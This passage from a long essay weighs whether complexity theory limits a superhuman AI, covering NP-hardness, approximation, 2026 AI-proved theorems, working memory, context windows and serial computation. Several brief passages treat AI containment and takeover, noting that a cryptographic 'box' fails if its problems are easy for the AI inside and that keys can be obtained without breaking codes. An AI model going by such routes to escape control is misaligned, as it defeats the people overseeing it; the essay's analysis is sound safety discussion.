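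Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, gives a bolder version in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the site of the investment firm Pebblebed. He complains that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", whereas hardness has an exact definition that covers every possible program, however clever. He argues that hard problems are so common in nature that any AI will be constrained by them, just as people are. He also suggests that engineers could build such constraints on purpose, as cryptographers do when they make an attacker solve a hard problem to read a message.

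Adams is right that the theorems apply to every program, but they also apply to people, so they give no information about the gap between the two. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson argues, in a passage that Gwern quotes, that even if P and NP differ, robots that wanted to defeat humanity would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

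Aaronson's comparison leaves out human tools, though. People plan delivery routes with software, not just with the abilities evolution gave them. An AI's advantage on a problem is therefore its lead over people using the best available programs. That lead may be much smaller than its lead over people working without software.

### Hard classes contain many easy problems

A problem can be NP-hard because of a few very hard cases that almost never come up. Programs called SAT solvers routinely solve 3-SAT and related problems in computer security and in checking software for errors. According to Gwern, planning problems translated into this form can have millions of variables and conditions. Exhaustive search would be hopeless at a thousandth of that size. The solvers succeed because practical problems usually contain patterns, so settling a few variables settles many others.

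Teachers of the subject have changed their advice accordingly. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls a cartoon from a 1979 textbook in which an employee tells his boss that he cannot find a fast method, but neither can a long line of famous people. The lesson used to be to give up after showing that a problem was NP-complete. Fortnow now treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, since good tools can solve many practical cases or come close to solving them.

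A nearly optimal solution to a hard problem is often good enough. For the travelling salesman problem, Gwern reports that programs have found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, a program had by 2007 found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest, which is less than half a kilometer too long for every thousand kilometers. Few companies would pay for the enormous amounts of computing it can take to eliminate the last fraction of a percent.

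This success refutes the claim that an AI could not plan large tours, but it also shows how little an AI could gain by planning them better. Even a perfect planner could shorten that route by at most 0.0474%. Where methods that need little computation already come this close to the best possible answer, a superhuman intelligence could add almost nothing. Its largest advantages should come on problems where current methods fall far short of that answer and better methods exist.

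Good approximations are also easier to find when the cities lie on a flat map. If the distances between cities could be any numbers, no fast method could guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P equals NP. Distances on a flat map obey the rules of geometry, which allows polynomial-time methods to come as close to the shortest tour as anyone specifies. Both versions of the problem are NP-hard, so NP-hardness alone does not determine whether good approximations are possible.

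A problem can also have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. In *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (2026), Aaronson describes the task of pairing n men with n women so that everyone gets a willing partner. For 20 couples there are about 2.4 billion billion possible pairings, but a standard method finds a good one in polynomial time without checking them all. Likewise, the 10^300 ways a protein could fold are weak evidence that its shape is hard to predict. Naam may be right that the problem is exponentially hard for some imaginable chains, but cells fold their own proteins quickly, and evolution has probably weeded out many chains that would not fold reliably. AlphaFold 2 had to learn only the kinds of chain that living things use.

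An agent can also change the problem. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person. The owner can paint lines or put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. These changes take money and permission as well as intelligence, so they are easier for a company that owns the warehouse than for a program that doesn't.

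### Faster machines and better algorithms

Complexity classes ignore constant factors, which are differences in speed that stay the same at every problem size, such as one machine running a program a thousand times as fast as another. Gwern argues that careful programming and specialized chips can make a program faster by several factors of ten, and that this lets one agent solve problems several times larger than another can. A powerful agent can also acquire more machines, whereas Naam's later calculations assumed a fixed amount of computing.

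This reply works when the computation required grows with the square or cube of the number of items. If it doubles with each added item, going from 50 items to 100 takes about a million billion times as much computation, which neither careful programming nor a larger budget will supply. On problems of this kind, the third step of the argument is correct as long as both agents use the same method.

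Agents can use different methods, and a better algorithm can help more than any realistic increase in hardware. If an agent can run 2^40 steps, about a trillion, a method that takes 2^n steps can handle 40 items. A method that takes 1.3^n steps is still exponential, but it can handle about 106. To handle 106 items with the first method, the agent would need 2^66 (about 74 billion billion) times as much computing. The better algorithm also makes extra hardware more useful, because a thousand times more computing adds 26 items rather than 10. The example is realistic, since before 2026 people had found methods for 3-SAT whose running time grew at roughly the slower rate.

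Some exponential methods are faster in practice than polynomial ones. For a problem with n = 100 items, a method that takes n^10 steps needs 10^20 steps, while one that takes 1.1^n needs about 14,000. The exponential method becomes slower only on much larger problems.

Gwern adds that widely believed conjectures about hardness might be false, and that some limits on ordinary computers do not apply to quantum computers. In November 2026, Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that an AI had proved a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The result narrows the second possibility by ruling out very large quantum speed-ups on most inputs when the task is to compute a yes-or-no property of a huge number of random bits. Quantum computers can still have large advantages on problems with more structure, such as simulating molecules.

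### Where the critics are on firmest ground

Some hard problems remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Suppose a host wants to split guests between two rooms to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half of the pairs on average. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 88% of the best possible number. Theorists had long suspected that no fast method could guarantee more, but their argument relied on Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026. As Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that many optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard technique does. OpenAI also released direct proofs of the main consequences, including the one about splitting guests.

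If P and NP differ, these results support Walsh's view that heuristics have limits. But they limit only what a method can guarantee on every input. The host's actual guests may be much easier to separate than the worst possible group, and a program could then do far better than 88%.

Cryptography is a stronger case because its designers want problems that are hard on average. In one common system, a computer makes a key by multiplying two large random prime numbers, and an attacker has to recover them from the product. Nearly every key is hard to break, so the attacker cannot wait for an easy one, and finding a number close to one of the primes is usually no help. The designers also try to remove any pattern a clever method could use. The usual replies to the complexity argument mostly fail here, and a message can stay secret from an opponent with a million times as much computing power.

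This hardness is an assumption, and a stronger one than P ≠ NP. The problems behind a code could be easy even if some other problems in NP are hard. Adams wrote that serious people mostly do not worry that strong AI will make cryptography obsolete. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. A box made of hard problems works only if the problems are hard for the AI inside, and people may misjudge which ones are.

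Attackers can often avoid the hard problem. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency intercepted computers in the mail to plant hardware in them, tapped cables that carried unencrypted data between data centers, and obtained keys through legal orders. None of these methods required a mathematical breakthrough. An AI that couldn't break sound cryptography could still read an encrypted file if it obtained the key some other way.

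No computer can solve an undecidable problem, and Walsh stresses that no growth in performance will change this. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Rice's theorem extends this result to almost any question about what programs compute. Unlike the limits on approximation and code-breaking, this limit does not depend on an unproved assumption. But it applies only to methods that must work for all programs. Fortnow observes that people usually understood how well-designed programs worked because someone had designed them to be understood, but he thinks that with neural networks we can, for the most part, only study how outputs respond to inputs. An AI could be much better than people at analyzing particular programs without having a method that works on all of them.

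### What AI proved and invented in 2026

Theorem proving tests the argument directly because it is one of the hard tasks in the first step. Finding a proof can take an immense search, even though checking one is quick. Ifeng's *After the Riemann hypothesis, the algebraic P≠NP is proved* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a 1956 letter about this from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, it could take over all the mental work mathematicians do on yes-or-no questions.

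AI systems have no such general method, but in 2026 they began to prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. OpenAI's release of October 6 contained 372 results. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an extension of an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work included 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Someone who relied on the complexity of theorem proving in general would not have predicted this. Evidently, at least many of the theorems mathematicians care about are easier to prove than the worst cases.

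AI also overturned an important belief about hardness. The exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved it false by finding faster methods. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, in a run that produced 14 million tokens. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

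The new methods are still slow. In OpenAI's, the exponent still grows with the number of variables, but more slowly than the number itself. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that the algorithm just tries every combination on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could ever store a problem large enough to benefit.

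Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result gives no faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem, whose best exact methods still take about 2^n steps in the worst case. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Theorists had also used the hypothesis to argue that simple methods for many other problems were close to the best possible. Those conclusions may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. Gwern was right that experts could be wrong about hardness, although correcting this mistake has not made any real problem faster to solve.

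Another result concerns minimum spanning trees. Given a set of towns and the cost of laying a cable between each pair, the task is to connect all the towns as cheaply as possible. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this a huge problem that had been open for decades, and says his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it. Khanna and his co-authors wrote that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked the work, then simplified and clarified it.

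Here too the practical gain is small. The best earlier method without random choices took slightly more than a fixed amount of time per connection, by a factor that grows extraordinarily slowly. Marius-Florin Cristian, in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*, notes that this factor is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. A method that uses random choices had already achieved linear time on average in 1995. The problem was never NP-hard, so a faster method for it does not affect the argument's claims about NP-hard problems. The result is better evidence about research ability, since an AI supplied the ideas on a problem where able people had been stuck. AI also contributed to *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding shortest routes through a network, which credits two versions of Astra with help on some of its proofs.

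Matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing and neural networks, has seen a larger theoretical gain and now has a proven limit. The method taught in school multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n³ steps, and people had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. For large enough tables, a thousand times more computing would let this method handle tables about 21 times as wide, compared with 10 times for the school method. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a smaller exponent (Aaronson, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026), so future systems cannot reduce it further, however intelligent they become.

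That week, Anthropic also published an AI proof that two algebraic classes, VP and VNP, differ, and OpenAI published another less than four hours later. Theorists have regarded this question as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The proofs concern two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant is quick to compute, but Aaronson explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The proven minimum is still far below the roughly 2^n steps that the best known method takes on a table with n rows, so a much faster method may exist.

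The results of 2026 therefore mainly weaken the first and third steps of the argument from complexity. Proving theorems is hard in general, yet AI systems went well beyond what people had managed by finding proofs and methods that people had missed, rather than by searching slightly further with the same methods. But this evidence comes from precisely stated problems whose answers a computer can often check, and we cannot tell from a list of successes how many attempts failed. It supports much weaker conclusions about planning a campaign or running a company, where nobody can check a proposed answer so easily.

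Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ has changed little. He had put it at 97%, lowered it to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis was disproved, and raised it to 96% after the VP and VNP proofs. The next day he wrote that he felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Such a proof would establish that no fast method solves every NP-hard problem exactly, but it would not determine how much better than people an AI could become at solving the cases people care about.

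## What a larger working memory buys

A person who adds 47 and 38 in their head uses working memory to hold the carried digit while adding the next column. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, define working memory as a system or set of processes that keeps mental representations temporarily available "for use in thought and action," a definition they expect most researchers to accept. Long-term memory stores the rest of what a person knows, and the person has to recall a stored fact before using it in a deliberate calculation.

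A computer's RAM is also temporary and quick to access, but a laptop can fill its RAM with a film without relating the film's parts to one another. Bostrom was interested in this ability to relate things, and he warned against comparing RAM and working memory by size. In the passage on AI Impacts, he suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might intuitively grasp complex relationships that people can only work through by slow calculation. If so, and if parallel computing power can act as working memory, as Sotala proposed, extra processors could improve the quality of a mind's thinking as well as the quantity.

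### The human limit

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed a wide range of experiments and argued that the limit is lower, at three to five chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as a unit. The limit varies with the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can recall about eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colors and one or two shaded cubes.

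Words and digits have an advantage partly because people can silently repeat them. When Chen and Cowan prevented this in an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, participants recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the limit. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* explains that some think the mind has a fixed number of slots, while others think it has a single resource spread more thinly with each added item.

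People with larger working memories tend to reason better. Hagemann and colleagues cite an analysis of 86 samples in which the average correlation between working memory capacity and intelligence was 0.48. Individual tests measure these abilities imperfectly, so other analyses combined several tests to estimate each ability and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.85. At 0.72, the two abilities share about half their variation.

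The correlation could arise without a larger memory making anyone more intelligent, for example because motivated people may do better on both kinds of test. Hagemann and colleagues therefore interfered with working memory directly, by giving 60 people a standard test of abstract reasoning while each also performed one of four distracting tasks. Occupying the part of working memory that directs attention lowered the scores, and the distraction accounted for 15% of the variation in them. In a second study, the same distractions accounted for 40% of the variation in scores on working memory tests. Working memory does seem to affect reasoning, but other things matter too. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021), in *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands cannot be used to test…*, add that nobody yet knows what mechanism links working memory and reasoning.

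### Training working memory

If working memory capacity limits reasoning, enlarging it should help, and many researchers have tried to enlarge it through practice. Three meta-analyses average the results of many such experiments. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues covered 87 publications. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covered 55 studies and separated span training, in which people recall a list after a short delay, from updating training, in which they keep revising what they hold in mind. *Can we enhance working memory?* pooled 33 comparisons with 2,729 participants. The effects below are differences between trained and untrained groups in standard deviations. On an IQ scale, one standard deviation is 15 points.

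| Analysis | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Melby-Lervåg and colleagues | Tasks very similar to the practiced one | about 0.8 |
| Melby-Lervåg and colleagues | Other working memory tasks | about 0.3 |
| Melby-Lervåg and colleagues | Reading, arithmetic, and verbal and nonverbal ability | under 0.1 on average |
| Fu and colleagues | Abilities beyond working memory, after updating training | 0.12 |
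| Fu and colleagues | Abilities beyond working memory, after span training | 0.008 |
| *Can we enhance working memory?* | Ability to solve unfamiliar problems | 0.007 |

Even the 0.12 gain from updating training would be less than two IQ points. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also found a small gain of 0.10 in adults' nonverbal ability, but *Working memory training in healthy young adults* gives reasons to doubt it. The five largest effects behind that figure came from experiments with fewer than 20 people per group. In four of the five, the untrained group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, conclude that the overall effect of such training on abilities unlike those trained is zero.

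These results are weak evidence that working memory matters little for intelligence, though they are often read that way. People became much better at the practiced task and only slightly better at other tests of working memory, so the training barely enlarged their capacity. Nobody has given a person room for 40 chunks and then tested their reasoning. The correlations come from people whose capacities are mostly between three and five chunks, so we can't extend them to a mind with ten times that capacity. To estimate what such a mind would gain, we have to look at the tasks themselves.

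### When extra capacity pays

A set of *n* items contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Four items make 6 pairs, eight make 28, and 40 make 780. If a mind's output is the number of pairs it can consider at once, a tenfold increase in capacity, from four items to 40, multiplies its output by 130.

This count exaggerates the advantage, because people can write things down. Suppose a detective has 40 witness statements, any two of which might contradict each other. A detective who could hold all 40 in mind would read each statement once. One who can hold only four can keep three in mind, read the other 37 against them, then move on to the next three. This takes 286 readings, about seven times as many. With room for eight statements, the same method takes 135. So when the task is comparing pairs, speed increases roughly in proportion to capacity.

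The advantage grows when more items have to be considered together. Three statements may contradict one another even though any two of them are consistent. Forty statements form 9,880 trios. A detective who can hold only three statements in mind while reading another can check at most three new trios per reading, so checking them all takes at least 3,296 readings, more than 80 times as many as the detective with the larger memory needs. Doubling memory capacity cuts the number of readings to about half for pairs and about a quarter for trios, provided the capacity is well above three and there are many more statements than it can hold.

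On other tasks, a larger capacity doesn't help. Someone adding a long column of figures needs to remember only the running total and the next figure, and would work no faster with room for 40 numbers. The same is true of any job that splits into small independent parts. Some tasks have a threshold. If a puzzle requires holding five facts in mind at once, a solver without notes will fail with room for only four, and room for a sixth adds nothing.

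Storing items is different from storing the relationships between them. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, showed people lists of words and then tested them on one word from each list. They made more errors as the lists grew, but their wrong answers were usually other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. They still remembered the words but had lost track of which belonged where. If human working memory is limited mainly by how many such links it can hold, a mind that could store 40 words might still be unable to keep track of the 780 possible relationships between pairs of them.

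### Chunks, notes and an ant

People get around their small working memories partly by learning larger chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123. An American who recognizes the emergency number, James Bond's number, a beginners' course and a simple count can remember four chunks instead of twelve separate digits. Chunks take time to learn and help only with familiar material. An AI could learn them too, so they do not remove the advantage of a larger working memory.

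Written notes are a more general substitute for a larger working memory. A person doing long multiplication on paper handles only two or three digits at a time, however long the numbers are. This suggests an argument that people and machines are not deeply different: with enough paper and time, a person could follow every step an AI takes, so an AI can't think anything a person couldn't.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* answers this argument with the example of an ant that has galaxies of notebooks and billions of years. Gwern grants that such an ant might come to understand human civilization, but objects that none has existed or ever will, and that the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. Gwern also asks how the ant came to be set up to use its notebooks well.

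The objection about where the understanding is located matters less for power than the objections about time and set-up. If the ant and its notebooks together produced correct plans in time to carry them out, its rivals would have to take them seriously. But a plan that takes a billion years to work out is no use in any contest. The ant also needs someone else to write the procedure for choosing which page to read next, because it could not write one itself. People can write their own procedures, which makes a person with a notebook far more capable than the ant.

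Notes are least useful when nobody knows which of them belong together. A scientist with a million notes has about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare. If two notes together would solve a problem, the scientist can find them only by suspecting a connection or by luck. A mind that could hold many more of the notes at once would have a better chance of noticing the connection. Bostrom's suggestion about intuitive grasp is most plausible for problems like this, although no experiment has tested it.

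### What theory says about trading memory for time

The detective with room for four statements makes up for a small memory by spending more time. Theorists have studied how far a computer can do the same, often using a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on long tapes divided into cells. Rather like the ant, it follows a fixed set of rules and looks at only a few cells at once, yet it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, given enough tape and time.

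Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that a Turing machine can redo any computation of *t* steps using only about √*t* cells of memory. The exact bound is proportional to √(*t* log *t*). The best previous bound, from the 1970s, was *t*/log *t*. For a computation of a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the older method needs about 25 billion cells and the new one about 6 million.

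The proof divides the computation into blocks of *b* steps. The result of each block depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks, so the machine can find the final result by working backward through these dependencies to the beginning. There can be *t*/*b* levels of dependence. If the machine stores a result of about *b* cells at every level, it needs about *t* cells and has saved nothing. But James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to use the same cells at every level, by adding new results to the data already there and removing them later. This reduces the memory needed to about *b* cells plus a small amount for each of the *t*/*b* levels. The total is smallest when *b* is close to the square root of *t*.

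Saving memory this way takes far more time, because the machine keeps recomputing results it had no room to store. Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026), in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*, give the running time as 2 raised to a power proportional to √(*t* log *t*). If the constant of proportionality is one, a computation of 10,000 steps could take about 10^110 steps with this method. Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025) reports that the method is unlikely to have practical uses.

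Williams's theorem also didn't fully cover ordinary computers, because they can jump straight to any location in memory. Henzinger and colleagues report that an OpenAI manuscript has since extended the idea to these computers, with a weaker bound of roughly *t*^(4/5). For a trillion steps, that is about 4 billion cells, ignoring smaller factors.

The theorem also implies that some problems that fit in *s* cells of memory take nearly *s*² steps to solve, which makes memory look more valuable. Ten times the memory can therefore hold problems that take almost a hundred times as long. Fortnow's CACM post *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* gives the intuition that a computer can reuse memory but not time.

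None of this directly measures the value of a larger working memory. The memory in these theorems is all storage, including the tapes, so in the ant's case they limit the number of notebooks, not the size of its brain. They do show that there is a general method for replacing memory with time, but the known method is too slow to be practical. On particular tasks, the replacement can take much less extra time, as it did for the detective.

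### Context windows

A language model's closest equivalent to working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account at once. It includes the user's documents, the conversation so far and the model's own written reasoning. Some windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for several novels. *ATLAS* (2026) warns against confusing how much text a model accepts with what it can do with that text, or how quickly its performance declines as the text gets longer.

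Models can become much less accurate on long inputs, even when those inputs fit within their reported context windows. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), the Italian model Velvet-14B scored 85.5% on inputs of 4,000 tokens, 34.4% at 16,000 and zero at 32,000, although its reported window was 128,000 tokens. The scores of other models, particularly the Qwen3 family, fell much less. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All 26 were less accurate with the longer input, and three large Llama models lost more than 25 percentage points.

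The position of the information matters too. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three models were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the text. One of them, Jev, chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing freely. On another benchmark, its accuracy fell from 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on texts of around 20,000. The longer texts had different and possibly harder questions, so length may not explain the whole drop.

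In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test, because it separated three uses of a long text. They gave 30 models inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In recall tasks, the models had to give a fact stated in the text. In state-tracking tasks, they read a long series of changes and had to give the final result, such as where some balls ended up after someone repeatedly swapped the cups covering them. In pattern-learning tasks, they had to learn from many examples, for instance by using a chess player's games to predict that player's next move.

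Recall hardly changed as the inputs grew, but state tracking declined steadily. Pattern learning should have become easier with more examples, and it sometimes improved at moderate lengths before declining too. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, some models' scores on the two harder kinds of task fell by as much as 80%. At 512,000 tokens, leading models from the first half of 2026 and the following summer, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were close to perfect on recall but often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing on the cup game and two similar tasks.

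The cup game needs very little working memory, because a player has to remember only where the balls are now, however long the input gets. Many models instead wrote out every swap, and one Qwen model ran out of tokens at step 817. Raising the reasoning limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but doubling it again made little further difference.

A context window is therefore more like an open notebook than human working memory. The models did well at finding sentences in a book-length text but badly at the cup game. A person could follow the cup game to the end, given enough time, but could not recite a 300-page book after one reading. The units also differ, because a token is always short, while a single chunk can represent a lot of information. Dividing a window of 128,000 tokens by four chunks therefore doesn't show that a model has 32,000 times a person's working memory.

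More hardware allows a longer context window but doesn't ensure that a model will use it well. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that longer windows during training improved performance up to an intermediate length and then made it worse, including on questions that came with no document.

A model can also use external memory, much as a person uses notes. The most common method is retrieval, in which a search program finds a few relevant passages and puts only those in the window. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which retrieval restored accuracy that models had lost on long texts. Retrieval helps partly because irrelevant material can lower accuracy even when the needed facts are present. It suits recall, where the answer is in one or two places, but it would not help with the cup game, where missing a single swap can make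 the answer wrong.

For that kind of task, a model needs a place to store the current state and update it. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code, because they wanted to test what models could do unaided. Outside the test, a model could write a short program that stores each ball's position and updates it after every swap, which would give the right answer at any length. This works as long as the rules are clear enough to program, but Yen and colleagues point out that many real tasks are less structured, and in those a model has to track the changes itself.

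## What faster thinking buys, and what has to wait

Faster thinking is easier to imagine than a much larger working memory, because it is like having more time. Sotala argues that even a 10% speed advantage, which adds more than a month a year, would let a mind outcompete any rival with the same skills and resources. At a hundred times human speed, a problem that takes a mathematician ten years would take about five weeks. The return is proportional, because doubling the speed halves the time. But this assumes that the thinker knows how to use the extra time and never has to wait for anything.

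### The speed explosion

Some writers have argued that faster AI could speed up the design of faster computers. Suppose computers double in speed every two years while people design them, and AI systems that think at human speed then take over the design work. Their first doubling takes two years. If they move to the new machines after each doubling, they work twice as fast on the next one, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. If this pattern continued, the times would add up to four years, by the end of which speed would have increased without limit.

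Chalmers traces this argument to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Yudkowsky later marked his article "obsolete", and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse the argument from hardware trends. Chalmers says the laws of physics would stop the process before it reached infinity. He still thinks it could go far beyond human speed, since human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits.

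Sotala mentions a nearer obstacle, the need to build the computers. Suppose each generation takes two years to design, as the designers experience it, plus six months in a factory that never gets faster. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, then take nine years instead of the four they would take without the factory time. After that, each doubling takes about six months, however fast the designers think. That is still four times the original pace, but growth is now only exponential.

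The argument also requires each new computer to run a single chain of thought faster. Sotala observed in 2012 that recent gains in computing power had come increasingly from parallel computation, which may not provide that speedup.

### Problems that take one step at a time

Some long jobs split up well. To add a million numbers, 500,000 people can each add one pair, then half of them can add the results in pairs, and so on. This gives the total after 20 rounds, and doubling the list adds only one more round. Other jobs seem to need a number of rounds that grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

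Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use a definition from complexity theory to separate parallel problems from serial ones. The definition uses circuits made of simple components arranged in layers, where each layer works on the results of earlier ones. A circuit's width is the number of components in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. A problem of size N is parallel if a circuit can solve it with a width that grows no faster than a fixed power of N and a depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log N. Theorists call this class TC, and Liu and colleagues call every problem outside it inherently serial. They assume, as most theorists do, that some problems in P are inherently serial, but nobody had proved this when they wrote.

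They illustrate the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. This is an analogy, not an example of the formal definition, because an ordinary Sudoku grid has a fixed size.

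A better formal example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes in steps according to a fixed rule. In the automaton called Rule 110, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on itself and its two neighbors, so eight short instructions cover every case. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. A general method that let parallel machines skip far ahead in Rule 110 would therefore let them skip ahead in every ordinary program too. If there is no such method, finding the state of a cell after a million steps requires working through the steps in order. Having one processor for each cell helps, but adding many more does little. A machine with twice the serial speed completes twice as many steps in the same time.

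Predicting a physical system can also require working step by step. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another can reproduce any computation, so an accurate general method for predicting their collisions has to work this way.

### Why language models write out their steps

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, passes every question, short or long, through the same fixed number of layers. Earlier researchers proved that such a network, in a single pass, can solve only problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, a class called TC⁰. If a problem needs more dependent steps as it gets larger, the network eventually runs out of layers. Making the network much wider could compensate, but Liu and colleagues explain that the width needed can grow exponentially.

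A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. After each token, it runs the text so far through all its layers again. A thousand tokens of reasoning therefore give it a thousand passes, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones.

Experimental results fit the theory. Liu and colleagues report that longer chains of reasoning beat majority voting on four sets of mathematics problems, even when both methods used the same number of tokens. In majority voting, a model answers many times and the most common answer is chosen. On a simulated walking task, an eight-layer network did better than a four-layer network with layers 16 times as wide. Majority voting is a crude way to use parallel computation, though, so we can infer little from its weaker results about what well-organized copies of a model could do.

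Taking many steps isn't always enough. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start with random noise and refine it repeatedly. Liu and colleagues prove that if the underlying network has constant depth, a diffusion model can solve only TC⁰ problems, even with infinitely many refinements. The theorem does not apply if the network is poorly trained or if the answer becomes more complex as the problem grows. The result fits with practice. Image quality stopped improving after about 300 steps, and a text model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

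Liu and colleagues note that their argument concerns the general case, so a parallel method may handle most of the examples that people meet. A parallel method may also give an approximate answer that is good enough. But they construct decision problems in which even a nearly optimal policy is inherently serial, so approximation does not always help. They built those problems to prove the point, and nobody knows how common such problems are in practice. They add that for problems harder than P, the amount of computation matters more than its order.

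Their theory supports the claim that on some problems, a faster thinker will beat any feasible number of slower ones. This is narrower than the title of their paper might suggest. Someone would have to examine actual engineering and strategic work to find out how much of it is like this.

### A puzzle that only speed could solve

In 1996, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner published a design for a mathematical puzzle meant to take just as long when several computers share the work. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) illustrates this property by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months. To make the puzzle, the designer multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by the product and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps on each new result a set number of times.

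Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* reproduces a small example from the original instructions. It uses the primes 11 and 23, whose product is 253. Starting from 2, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 253 each time, ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. Each number depends on the one before it, so a second person with a calculator would be no help. The designer knows the primes and can use them to skip most of the work.

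In April 1999, Rivest set a full-sized version to mark the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required about 80 trillion squarings with a product of roughly 617 digits. According to MIT News, he expected it to take 35 years of continuous computing, even with the solver buying the fastest available computer every year.

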